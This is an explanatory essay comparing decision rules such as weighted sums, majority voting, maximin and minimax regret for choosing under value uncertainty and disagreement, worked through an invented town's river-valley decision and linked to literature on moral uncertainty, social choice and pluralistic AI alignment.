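# Do decision procedures that are robust to value uncertainty accommodate diverse values better?

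## The choice problem and the rules that compete to solve it

Councils, hospital boards and legislatures choose on behalf of people who hold different values, and they are often unsure which of those values are right. Philosophers, economists and planners have proposed many procedures for such choices. A long-standing one scores everything that matters on a single scale and picks the option with the highest total. A robust rule instead picks an option that is acceptable across a whole set of value systems, or across many ways of weighting them, even if another option does better on the best estimate. Such a rule might also be expected to be fair, since an option that is tolerable under every set of values should be tolerable to the people who hold them. Some rules meet this expectation better than others, and the differences are clearest when all the rules are applied to the same choice.

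A value system is a consistent way of scoring options as better or worse. A person or a group can hold one. Moral theories such as utilitarianism, which ranks acts by the total welfare they produce, are also value systems. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call an option's numerical score its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and point out that some theories only rank options without giving them numbers. Many rules also give each value system a weight, which can be the share of the population that holds it or a credence, which is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is the correct one.

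### A town with four options

An invented town has to decide what to do with its river valley. It can build a Dam, declare a Reserve, adopt a Mixed plan that does some of both, or limit itself to Small works. Three value systems bear on the decision.

| Value system | Weight | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 0.45 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 35 |
| Nature | 0.35 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
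| Equality | 0.20 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 45 |

The weights of 45 per cent for Prosperity, 35 per cent for Nature and 20 per cent for Equality can be either the shares of residents who hold each view or a single planner's credences in the three. The scores share one scale, so ten points of Prosperity count for as much as ten points of Nature. Several of the rules depend on this strong assumption.

Almost everyone who works on such problems accepts the Pareto principle, which says that if every value system ranks one option above another, the decision should too. A slightly stronger version allows some value systems to rank the options equally. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates this version with a dinner order. Jane can have foie gras or a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, which would make the dishes equally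 good, but she finds it somewhat plausible that it does, which would make the risotto better. No view she takes seriously favours the foie gras, so the risotto dominates it, and she can choose the risotto without deciding whether animal welfare has moral value.

Striking out dominated options would still leave the town council with all four. The Dam is the unique best option for Prosperity and the Reserve for Nature, so nothing can dominate either. The Mixed plan isn't dominated by them because it beats the Dam on Nature and the Reserve on Prosperity. Small works comes closest to elimination. The Mixed plan outscores it on Prosperity (60 to 35) and Nature (50 to 40), and Small works survives only because it scores higher on Equality (45 to 30).

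It therefore needs a further rule, and four established ones give it four different answers.

| Rule | Instruction | What the rule needs to know | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiply scores by weights, add, take the highest total | Weights; score differences that compare across value systems | Dam |
| Pairwise majority | Take the option that wins every head-to-head vote | Weights, used as votes; rankings only | Reserve |
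| Minimax regret | Make the largest shortfall from any value system's best score as small as possible | The list of value systems; comparable score differences | Mixed plan |
| Maximin | Make the lowest score as high as possible | The list of value systems; comparable score levels | Small works |

Elections can produce the same kind of disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it is easy to find cases in which different methods pick different winners from the same ballots. The town's case is more extreme because every option wins under at least one of the rules.

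Suppose the council may toss a fair coin between the Dam and the Reserve. The toss has expected scores of 50, 50 and 55, which beat those of Small works (35, 40 and 45) on all three value systems. Small works is therefore undominated only if the council compares single options. It also cannot win a weighted sum under any set of weights, because either the Dam or the Reserve will always have a higher total. Yet maximin selects it. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which weighs waiting times against opening hours in a healthcare service, describes a similar effect, in which a rule that guards against the worst weighting in a plausible set can select an undominated arrangement that is optimal under no single weighting. Defenders of the weighted sum can call this a defect of the robust rule. Supporters of the robust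 rule can reply that the town will build only one option in its valley, and that residents who lose the toss will have to live with a score of zero.

### What "optimising a single objective" can mean

Critics and defenders of "a single objective" often have different practices in mind. The narrowest is to serve one value system and ignore the rest. Philosophers call this My Favorite Theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes it as following whichever moral theory one has the most credence in. A planner in the town who followed this rule would choose Prosperity and build the Dam.

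The same entry notes that the rule disregards a 49 per cent credence that an act is monstrous if a theory with the remaining 51 per cent slightly favours it. The rule's advice also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the planner comes to see Prosperity as two doctrines, one about wages and one about profits, which have nearly identical scores and receive credences of 0.23 and 0.22. Nature, at 0.35, is now the favourite, so the rule recommends the Reserve instead of the Dam, although the planner's view of the valley has hardly changed.

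A second practice is to maximise one fixed aggregate of all the value systems. The standard example is the weighted sum, which philosophers call expected choiceworthiness when the weights are credences in moral theories. In the town it agrees with My Favorite Theory, but the two can lead to very different choices. In another of MacAskill's cases a doctor, Susan, can give a drug to one human patient, give it to two chimpanzees, or split it. She gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, splitting the drug scores 99 and treating only the human scores 100. If it counts fully, splitting scores 199 and treating only the chimpanzees scores 200. Splitting ranks first on neither theory, so a doctor who follows just one of them never chooses it. But it has the highest weighted sum, 149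 against at most 100 for the alternatives.

Economists call the fixed aggregate a social welfare function, and its utilitarian form adds up everyone's welfare on a common scale. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports that researchers usually justify their function by a mixture of conjecture about what society values, empirical work on preferences and mathematical convenience. A council that maximises such a function includes every value system, but its decision relies on somebody's estimate of how those systems trade off.

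Often nobody knows the aggregate, so analysts collect choices or ratings from many people, fit one scoring function to the pooled data and maximise that instead. This function is a proxy that can differ from the aggregate. If the town asked every household to choose between pairs of options, and each answered according to its value system, 65 per cent would choose the Dam over the Mixed plan and 65 per cent would choose it over Small works. But the weighted sums are 55 for the Dam, 50.5 for the Mixed plan and 38.75 for Small works, so the Dam's lead over Small works is more than three times its lead over the Mixed plan. The choices miss this difference because they don't record how strongly each household prefers one option to another.

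*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) offers a way to measure this sort of loss within one person. It models the person as having several weighted priorities and scores a decision rule by the weighted sum of its utilities. The loss from learning is the gap between the best attainable sum and the sum that a learned rule achieves. The paper calls this gap regret, but an option's regret in minimax regret is measured against the best score under each value system separately. The paper does not claim that the person would most prefer the rule with the highest sum.

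These distinctions matter for the argument about robustness because a good objection to one practice may not apply to another. The objection that a single objective shuts minorities out is true of My Favorite Theory by construction. The weighted sum does count a minority's scores, so the objection to it has to be that other scores may still outweigh them every time. If a fitted proxy serves people badly, the data may be at fault, and a robust rule that uses the same data could have the same problem.

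### Robust rules have objectives too

Robust rules are also a form of optimisation. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, showed that eleven measures of robustness from the planning literature each turn an option's results across many scenarios into a single number, in up to three steps: transforming the results, selecting some of them, and combining those selected. Maximin keeps an option's worst score, while minimax regret first converts the scores into shortfalls and then keeps the largest. Under either rule, the planner picks the option with the best resulting number. The eleven measures include the plain average over all scenarios, known as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Applied to the town's value systems, that average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it selects the Reserve.

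The rules differ in which function they maximise, what they need to know to compute it, and what happens when some of that knowledge is wrong. Errors in the weights can change which option the weighted sum picks. If 0.05 of the weight moves from Prosperity to Nature, so that each has 0.40, the Dam's total falls to 50 and the Reserve's rises to 52. No survey could rule out an error that small, yet it switches the town's choice from flooding the valley to fencing it off. Maximin and minimax regret use no weights, so the same error does not affect their choices.

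One weakness of these rules is that their choices depend on which value systems are on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that both rules require the chooser to fix in advance which possibilities count, with each either fully included or fully excluded. They write about uncertainty over facts, but the point also applies to values. If Equality is removed from the town's list, maximin switches from Small works to the Mixed plan, whose lowest score is now 50. Including a value system can change the choice in this way whether it has a fifth of the weight or a hundredth.

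Dominitz and Manski propose to soften this boundary by giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1; unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one. When they multiply welfare by these degrees, minimax regret still meets their three conditions for a reasonable rule, but maximin often does not. For example, if we add a fourth value system to the town's three and give it a membership of zero, every option scores zero under it, and that zero becomes the option's lowest score. Maximin then ranks all the options equally because of a value system nobody credits. Minimax regret is unaffected because it compares each option's largest regret, which an added zero does not change.

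The choice can also depend on how the theories' scores are placed on a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues explain that for many theories only the ratios between score differences are meaningful, so multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the theory unchanged. Equality's scores run from 30 to 60, while the other two theories use the full range from 0 to 100. Stretching Equality's scores to that range gives 67, 100, 0 and 50 in the table's order, without changing anything Equality implies on its own. The weighted sum still selects the Dam and the majority still selects the Reserve, but minimax regret switches to Small works because the Mixed plan now falls 100 points short of Equality's best option.

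Robust rules do not reliably rank options the same way. When McPhail and colleagues compared 72 ways of extending Adelaide's water supply across 125 scenarios of future climate, maximin and minimax regret put only 46 per cent of pairs of plans in the same order, about what chance would produce. In their two other cases, on an Italian lake and a stylised Dutch river, the agreement was between 89 and 98 per cent. These scenarios describe possible futures rather than value systems, but the calculation is the same for both, so advice to use a robust rule has to specify which one.

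### Where the question arose

Much of the formal work dates from around 1950. Abraham Wald published the maximin criterion in 1950, and Leonard Savage published minimax regret in 1951, both for choices in which the facts are uncertain. Milnor (1951) compared such criteria by the axioms they satisfy in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum.

Kenneth Arrow asked a parallel question about groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century puzzle. Three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting gives no best option. The town avoids this problem because the Reserve beats all its rivals. Arrow proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can turn every possible combination of rankings of three or more options into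 a collective ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimity, it has no dictator, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. He allowed only rankings as inputs because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Later theorists, including Amartya Sen, studied what becomes possible with richer information, such as the town's table of comparable scores.

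Philosophers approached the subject as a problem for the individual conscience. Catholic theologians had argued in the seventeenth century over whether one may act on a moral opinion that is merely probable, but the current debate took off with Ted Lockhart's 2000 book. Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, gives the book's main principle as doing whatever one is most confident is morally permissible. Someone who doubts that eating sirloin is permissible but has no such doubts about tofu should therefore eat the tofu. For cases where rightness comes in degrees, Lockhart amended the principle to maximising expected rightness. The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness descends from that amendment. Weatherson objects that a good person visits a sick friend out of care for the friend, and has no duty to be moved by a general wish to do the right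 thing, whatever it turns out to be.

Planners came to the question of values last, through work on floods, droughts and energy systems whose future nobody could forecast. Their term is deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies to situations in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" how a system works, how probable its futures are, or how to value the outcomes. This definition covers both the disagreement among Arrow's voters, who each know what they want, and the uncertainty of Lockhart's diner, who does not know what is right.

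## Being unsure about values and disagreeing about them

Each rule does the same arithmetic whether the town's 0.35 for Nature is a planner's credence or a share of the residents. Some writers have gone further and proposed that a method for handling one person's moral doubt will also suit a population that disagrees. But much of the case for robust decision-making rests on doubt, and the people affected by a decision may be sure of their values.

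### From disagreement to doubt

Kyle Bogosian argued for the proposal in 2017, in an article about building ethical behaviour into machines. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) both summarise his reasoning, which has five main premises:

1. People, moral philosophers among them, disagree deeply about which moral theory is correct.
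2. This makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate on a machine that follows any one theory.
3. With so many rivals in the field, any one theory is unlikely to be the right one.
4. There is nevertheless a correct theory, which people are still looking for.
5. Until they find it, a decision-maker should give some weight to the judgements of different theories.

Bogosian concludes that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, and that this would overcome the disagreement that held up earlier projects.

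The case for doubt is reasonable, since a planner who holds the town's weights as credences should give even the favourite theory, Prosperity, a 55 per cent chance of being wrong. But doubt doesn't remove the obstacle to cooperation. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* counts Bogosian among the supporters of maximising expected choiceworthiness. A machine that did this in the town would build the Dam, as would a machine that followed only Prosperity, and residents who hold Nature get a score of zero from both. The uncertain machine would side with those residents on other occasions, when the stakes were much higher by Nature's measure than by its rivals'. Whether that would win their cooperation depends on the residents, and the argument for doubt doesn't settle it.

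Boddington and her co-editors, who published Bogosian's article in a special journal issue, raise a related worry about the approach's assumption that one theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being it. One might describe a search for scientific truth this way, but many moral theorists would dispute the comparison. The editors also suspect that a procedure for choosing between theories belongs to politics rather than morality, because adjudicating between people who advocate different theories is a political problem. Bogosian had considered the further objection that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about how probable each theory is. He accepted that this would lead to some errors but saw no alternative. The editors reply that keeping a human involved in the decision is a familiar alternative.

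### Cinemas, holidays and charity

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is hard to identify the right response to moral disagreement. She begins with easier cases. In one, Alice and Bob want to see a film, but Alice believes the cinema is open and Bob believes it is closed. A machine that decides for them can treat their opinions as evidence, assign perhaps a 50% chance that the cinema is open, and then keep them at home or investigate further. If it already knows that the cinema is closed, it doesn't need to accommodate Alice's belief. Robinson calls this an epistemic solution because it aims at the truth.

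Carla and Dan want to go on holiday together, but Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken about anything, so a machine that chose skiing as the better holiday would be solving the wrong problem. They need a fair or acceptable compromise based on what each of them wants.

Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, because she thinks people with means have a strong duty to help those in need. Fred thinks there is no such duty. They would enjoy the holiday equally, and each wants to go only if it is permissible, so their disagreement isn't about tastes. Robinson assumes that there is a fact of the matter, as there is about the cinema. But Emma and Fred can't settle it by walking down the road to look, and they may not agree on what would count as evidence.

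Expected choiceworthiness treats the couple like Alice and Bob. With even credences, and assuming that neglecting a real duty would be very bad and giving needlessly only mildly bad, it recommends donating. Fred then gives up his holiday for a duty he doesn't believe in. A compromise might have them donate half the money and take a cheaper trip, but Emma would think they had only half done their duty.

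The machine could also apply a moral theory or a set of principles, largely without regard to who holds which views. Robinson calls this a moral solution and finds it the weakest of the three. If the designer picks a theory, the people who reject it have no reason to go along with it. If the designer looks for principles that everyone accepts, or would accept under idealised conditions, those principles usually don't settle the hard cases.

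In these terms, Bogosian offers an epistemic solution to a problem that is partly about getting people to accept the result. Robinson does not think this rules the solution out, because an epistemic procedure can give everyone's opinion equal influence, and no compromise procedure can guarantee that everyone will accept the result. It is also unclear which approach is more likely to reach the moral truth. Pooling many people's moral views might correct individual errors, but if ethics resembles physics, a vote would produce the moral equivalent of folk physics.

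### Moral risk

Robinson argues that we can't choose between epistemic solutions and compromises just by asking whether a disagreement ought to make us doubtful. In Robinson's example, some people think morality demands a law requiring seat belts because it saves lives, and others find the law repugnant because it restricts freedom. A legislator might come to doubt whether the law is right and still be certain that a vote is the right way to decide. But people may also disagree about whether to vote, and the decision-maker then needs a method for settling that dispute. People may dispute that method too, so somebody eventually has to start with one that not everyone accepts.

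Robinson therefore proposes choosing the method with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how much would be lost by making it. The choice then depends partly on the quality of the information each method uses. In a decision about free healthcare, for example, a compromise that infers people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases may be riskier than an epistemic method that draws on the views of moral philosophers. The order may reverse if the compromise has better information or the epistemic method has worse evidence.

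The proposal is less neutral than it looks. To compare moral risks, a designer needs some idea of how likely each possible wrong is and how bad it would be, and an epistemic solution relies on the same judgments. Someone who favours compromise may hold that it is wrong to impose a view on residents even when the view is true. Robinson's framework can count this wrong among the possible losses, but the designer must then weigh it against the others. "Least risk" is also ambiguous. In the town, the Dam has the smallest expected shortfall from each value system's best option, at 37 points against 41.5 for the Mixed plan. But a planner who wants to limit the worst possible error would follow minimax regret and choose the Mixed plan. Robinson concedes that her proposal favours none of the three solutions in general. It is most useful for comparing particular designs once the designer has decided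 how to measure the losses.

### Thirty-five per cent and thirty-five people

Suppose the town has 100 residents, of whom 45 hold Prosperity, 35 Nature and 20 Equality, and that its planner has credences in the same proportions. The Dam's total of 55 is then both the residents' average score and the planner's expected score. All three scores apply among the residents, since the Dam scores 100 for 45 of them, 0 for 35 and 50 for 20. For the planner, only the correct theory's score measures what the Dam is worth. If the Dam is built, the planner runs a 35 per cent risk of a serious moral mistake, while 35 residents are certain to be disappointed.

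Evidence also matters differently under the two readings. A planner who reads a devastating critique of Nature can sensibly drop that view and divide its weight proportionally among the others. The Dam's lead over the Mixed plan then grows from 4.5 points to about 34. But the critique may not persuade the 35 residents. They still live in the town, and by their own values the Dam is still worth nothing. A planner who left them out of the calculation would be treating them like Alice, who gets no concession for her mistaken belief about the cinema.

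Overruling a theory such as Nature also doesn't harm it, so the planner has nothing to apologise or make up for. If the council overrules the 35 residents, it can apologise and make it up to them in a later decision, and they may reasonably complain if it never does.

People can also misreport what they think. Under the weighted sum, the Nature residents could claim that the Mixed plan is worth 63 to them when its true value is 50. Its total would rise from 50.5 to just over 55, enough to beat the Dam, and they would get an option worth 50 to them instead of one worth nothing. The planner's theories can't misreport in this way because they aren't agents with an interest in the result, though the planner may misread what Nature implies or be dishonest about it.

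Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, combine the two readings in a single weight. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin on which many diabetics may depend. They first use credences to represent the share of people who favour each moral theory, then lower the credence in utilitarianism where the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict consequences well. They think the robot should save the patient, as a simple rule about immediate danger requires, even if most people prefer utilitarianism.

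Their adjustment can differ from one action to another, and they prove that it can violate the Pareto principle. In an invented example, two theories score action A at 10 and 2, and action B at 9 and 1, so both prefer A. If the first theory has a weight of 0.1 when the robot assesses A and 0.9 when it assesses B, with the second theory taking the remainder, A totals 2.8 and B totals 8.2, so the robot picks B. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data, and they do not regard it as a defect. Their view is defensible if the weights measure how reliable each theory's assessment is, but if the weights stand for people, the robot has chosen an action that everyone ranks lower.

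### What the two problems share

Defenders of a single method for both can point out that the difference often doesn't affect the choice. In Robinson's example, a diner who cares about both health and taste will look for meals that do well on both, and so will a diner who thinks that only one of them matters but isn't sure which. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) builds on this similarity by formally treating moral uncertainty as a problem of social welfare, with theories in place of people. In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (2023), Hänni and Popper similarly take a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about people and apply it to theories.

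A second reply is that disagreement is a reason for doubt. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, call moral uncertainty the rational response to how widely reasonable people, and moral theories, diverge. If so, a planner who learns how the residents are divided ought to become less certain. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, turn this into a method by using a few groups with distinct moral preferences to represent a machine's uncertainty.

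But the share of a population that holds a view is not necessarily the right credence to give it. Suppose each of the 100 residents reached a view independently, with a 40 per cent chance of picking the correct value system and a 30 per cent chance of picking each of the other two. An outsider who starts out equally confident in all three learns that 45 residents favour Prosperity, 35 Nature and 20 Equality. Each extra supporter a view has over a rival multiplies the odds in its favour by four-thirds, so Prosperity's lead of ten over Nature multiplies them by about 18. The outsider should end up about 95 per cent confident in Prosperity, 5 per cent in Nature and less than 0.1 per cent in Equality. Treating the residents' views as evidence would therefore leave both minority views with little weight, even though each resident is only slightly better than chance.

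Now suppose that ten of the Prosperity residents copied their neighbours. Their opinions add no evidence, so Prosperity and Nature are tied at just under 50 per cent. The ten still have ten votes as citizens. How the residents formed their opinions therefore matters to an outsider who wants to learn from them, but not to an official counting their votes.

The same mathematics lies behind Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent and sufficiently competent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Steingrüber and Baum observe that real electorates almost never meet those conditions, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is in tension with doubt about whether moral questions have one, and it could be used to defend decisions by a panel of experts as easily as decisions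 by a democracy. Disagreement therefore supports doubt, but how much depends on who disagrees and why, so the share of people who hold a view can't generally be used as the credence in it.

### Claims that do not depend on being right

A different tradition starts with what a decision-maker owes to the people affected. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?*. Alignment is the problem of which goals or values an AI system should serve, and they understand it as the fair treatment of claims. They object that common answers, such as following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance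 when several parties are involved and don't address the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. They propose that systems follow principles that emerge from a fair process.

On this view, the Nature residents have a claim because the decision affects them, so the council can't dismiss it by saying that their values are probably false. This need not hold for every opinion, however. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, count disagreement as reasonable only when the outlooks involved are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and respect for individual rights.

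Claims can also differ in strength, which neither a credence nor a headcount measures. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A resident whose house would be under the reservoir presumably has a stronger claim than one who would miss the view.

Steingrüber and Baum test the view against the objection that designers coerce users by building contested values into machines. Their example is a shopping assistant that refuses to order meat. They see no coercion if the customer can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat in person, but there may be coercion if everyone has to shop through that assistant. The town's residents are like customers with only one assistant, because they share one valley and can't each choose a different plan for it.

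Even then, a vote may not supply the missing justification. Its rules rest on contested assumptions, such as equality between voters, and the principles everyone can accept may be too weak to decide anything. Steingrüber and Baum add that expected choiceworthiness might justify a decision to people who reject its result, since it was designed for cases where nobody can prove who is right. A democrat would have to show either that the rule is unsound or that it offers the wrong kind of justification. The second reply looks more promising in the town, because the rule can show that the planner's choice was reasonable given the planner's credences without giving the Nature residents a reason why those credences should govern their valley.

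Critics of social choice in machine ethics doubt that collecting opinions avoids moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish between weighing moral considerations, handling uncertainty and combining people's judgements. They describe a content moderator deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horror of war. Someone has to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record before there are any judgements to combine. Designers also choose whose judgements count, how to measure them and which procedure combines them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's judgements moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

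Schuster and Kilov object more broadly to three current techniques: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training models on human feedback and giving them a written constitution. They find that none provides enough evidence that a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these techniques only install norms in a machine, and that either experts or the public could choose the norms beforehand. This answers the objection to the techniques, but the public would still need a fair way to choose the norms.

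### Which results carry over

Theorems about the table of scores and weights hold whether the scores come from moral theories or from people. If the weighted sum picks the Dam, it does so whatever the weights mean, and Small works still cannot win. Arrow's theorem also applies to any set of rankings, whether they come from voters or from moral theories. However, some of its conditions, such as the ban on dictatorship, are less appealing when applied to theories. A town in which one resident's ranking always prevails is a dictatorship, but a planner who is 99 per cent confident in one theory wrongs nobody merely by letting it settle nearly everything.

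Results about strategic voting matter to the council but hardly at all to a planner deliberating alone. Further inquiry is often more useful to the planner, who may gain a great deal when in doubt by taking more time to study the arguments before deciding. If residents already know what they want, more study may only delay the decision.

Lotteries also show a difference between being unsure about values and disagreeing about them. A coin toss between the Dam and the Reserve has an expected total of 51, against 55 for the Dam, so a planner who maximises expected choiceworthiness has no reason to toss. The residents may still prefer the toss because it gives each side an equal chance, and people, unlike theories, can value having had a fair chance even after losing.

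Rules that ignore the weights, such as maximin and minimax regret, also need separate defences for uncertainty and for disagreement. A planner who disregards well-founded credences ignores evidence about which theory is correct, so the best reason to disregard credences is that they are unreliable. The council can't give that reason, because the town clerk can easily count the 45, 35 and 20 residents. It would have to argue instead that a large group's gain should not outweigh a small group's severe loss. This is a claim about fairness, and it could be made even if everyone were certain of their values.

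## What it means to accommodate diverse values

The town's residents could all agree that the council should accommodate their values and still disagree about whether it had done so. Work on fair decisions contains at least five standards for judging this:

- high average satisfaction, with each value system counting by its weight
- a floor, so that no value system does very badly
- a minimum share, so that every value system gets at least a set fraction of the best it could have had
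- influence in proportion to numbers
- acceptability to the people who lose out

The town's scores are enough to compare the options on average satisfaction, the floor and the minimum share, which the table sets at one half.

| | Dam | Reserve | Mixed plan | Small works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average score | 55 | 47 | 50.5 | 38.75 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| Weight of the value systems that get at least half of their best available score | 65% | 55% | 100% | 20% |

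The Dam has the highest average score, and Small works has the highest floor. The Mixed plan is the only option that gives every value system at least half of its best available score. The option with the highest floor differs from the one with the highest minimum share because no option gives Equality more than 60. The Mixed plan gives Equality 30, which is half of that maximum. Small works gives Prosperity 35, which is more than 30 but only about a third of what Prosperity gets from the Dam.

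The threshold of one half is arbitrary. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) defines a person's proportional share as 1/n of what she would get if she dictated every decision, where n is the number of people. If the three value systems count as three people, their shares are 33.3, 33.3 and 20, and both the Mixed plan and Small works provide them. If each value system's share follows its weight instead, the shares are 45, 35 and 12, and only the Mixed plan provides them. If the council counts 100 separate residents, each is owed at most one point, which is very little protection, but the Dam and the Reserve still fail to provide it.

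### Influence in proportion to numbers

Proportional influence needs something to divide, such as money, time, probability or a series of decisions. The residents who value nature make up 35 per cent of the town, but a single decision to flood the valley can't be divided to give them a 35 per cent share. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, call the choice of a single outcome "prima facie unfair" and instead study mixtures of outcomes, such as a city splitting its funds between a library and a concert hall, or a public broadcaster splitting its airtime between languages. In their model, each person either likes or dislikes each outcome, and a like-minded tenth of the population should get something it likes at least a tenth of the time.

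The council could give residents proportional influence through a lottery, drawing one resident at random and building that resident's favourite. The Dam would have a 45 per cent chance and the Reserve 55 per cent, because Equality's residents also rank the Reserve first. According to *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024), proportional sharing reduces to this rule when everyone ranks the options without ties. The lottery's expected average is 50.6, almost the same as the Mixed plan's 50.5, but either Prosperity or Nature is certain to get nothing. Aziz and his co-authors accept that a single outcome is traditionally preferred to a lottery for rare decisions with high stakes, which would include the valley.

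A series of decisions can avoid some of this harshness. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if the most popular option wins every time, a fixed group of 51 per cent of voters can get its way in every decision. They want a group whose members always agree with each other to approve of the outcome in at least as large a share of the decisions as its share of the voters. If the town had 20 identical valleys, majority voting would produce 20 Reserves, while a proportional rule would give Prosperity's residents nine Dams.

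Even this guarantee can be weaker than it looks. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, two of four voters agree on an option in all eight rounds, so they should get four decisions they approve of. A weak version of the standard counts a decision if either of them approves of it, so a sequence passes even if each approves of only two decisions, as long as these are different decisions. The stronger version requires at least one of the two voters to approve of four.

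### What losers can accept

People who lose may accept a result because they expect to win another time. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes this as how repeated voting rules are meant to keep minorities taking part. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) discusses a related measure, the "dry spell", the number of times in a row one person can lose.

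Aziz and his co-authors give a formal test that can serve as a proxy for acceptability. Under this test, a group may object to a proposal if its members would do better by pooling their shares of power. A group with 35 per cent of the population can enforce another outcome with a probability of 35 per cent, and the test assigns no value to the remaining probability.

On the town's scores, no single option passes this test. Nature's residents object to the Dam, since a 35 per cent chance of the Reserve is worth 35 to them and the Dam is worth zero. Prosperity's residents object to the Reserve and to Small works, because a 45 per cent chance of the Dam is worth 45 to them. The Mixed plan also fails, because Nature and Equality together could enforce a 55 per cent chance of the Reserve. That chance is worth 55 to Nature and 33 to Equality, while the Mixed plan is worth 50 and 30. The lottery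 among residents passes, but the test assumes that every group is entitled to a lottery, and a town that would never draw lots for its valley has little reason to accept that assumption.

### One outcome for everyone or one each

Much of the theory of fair division is about goods that people take home separately, and its best-known standard is that nobody should envy anybody else's portion. Conitzer and his co-authors explain why that standard makes little sense for shared decisions. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Indian, but whichever restaurant they choose, they eat the same food, so Alice would gain nothing by changing places with Bob. Likewise, the town's residents would gain nothing by changing places with each other, because they share the same valley.

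The conflict is much milder if different people can receive different outcomes. A planner who advises households on their own gardens can suggest a vegetable patch to one and a pond to another. Giving every household its favourite satisfies all five standards at once, unless one household's choice affects its neighbours. If a pond would flood the vegetables next door, for example, the decision becomes a shared one again.

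Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, introduced a vocabulary that helps to separate these cases. They write about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable.
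- A steerable model can answer faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Steerable pluralism is the closest to the garden planner, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalising a model for each user as one form of it. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives to allow. An Overton pluralistic adviser could usefully explain the case for all four valley plans to every resident, but the council would still have to choose one. Distributional pluralism works like the lottery among residents, since each answer expresses one view but over many answers each view has influence in proportion to its support. Sorensen and colleagues mention the drawback that the model often repeats a common opinion even if it is harmful.

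Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that common training methods reduce distributional pluralism. They compared models before and after training on human preferences, using survey questions that people in several countries had answered. In nearly every comparison, the model's answers were further from the human distribution after this training. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero means identical distributions. These models are now several generations old.

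### Values without a common measure

Average satisfaction, the floor and the minimum share all treat the town's scores as real measurements. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) denied that all values can be measured on one scale. If they could, he wrote, moral decision would be "an operation which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he adds that values can clash within one person as well as between people, so even a single row of the town's table may combine values that have no common measure.

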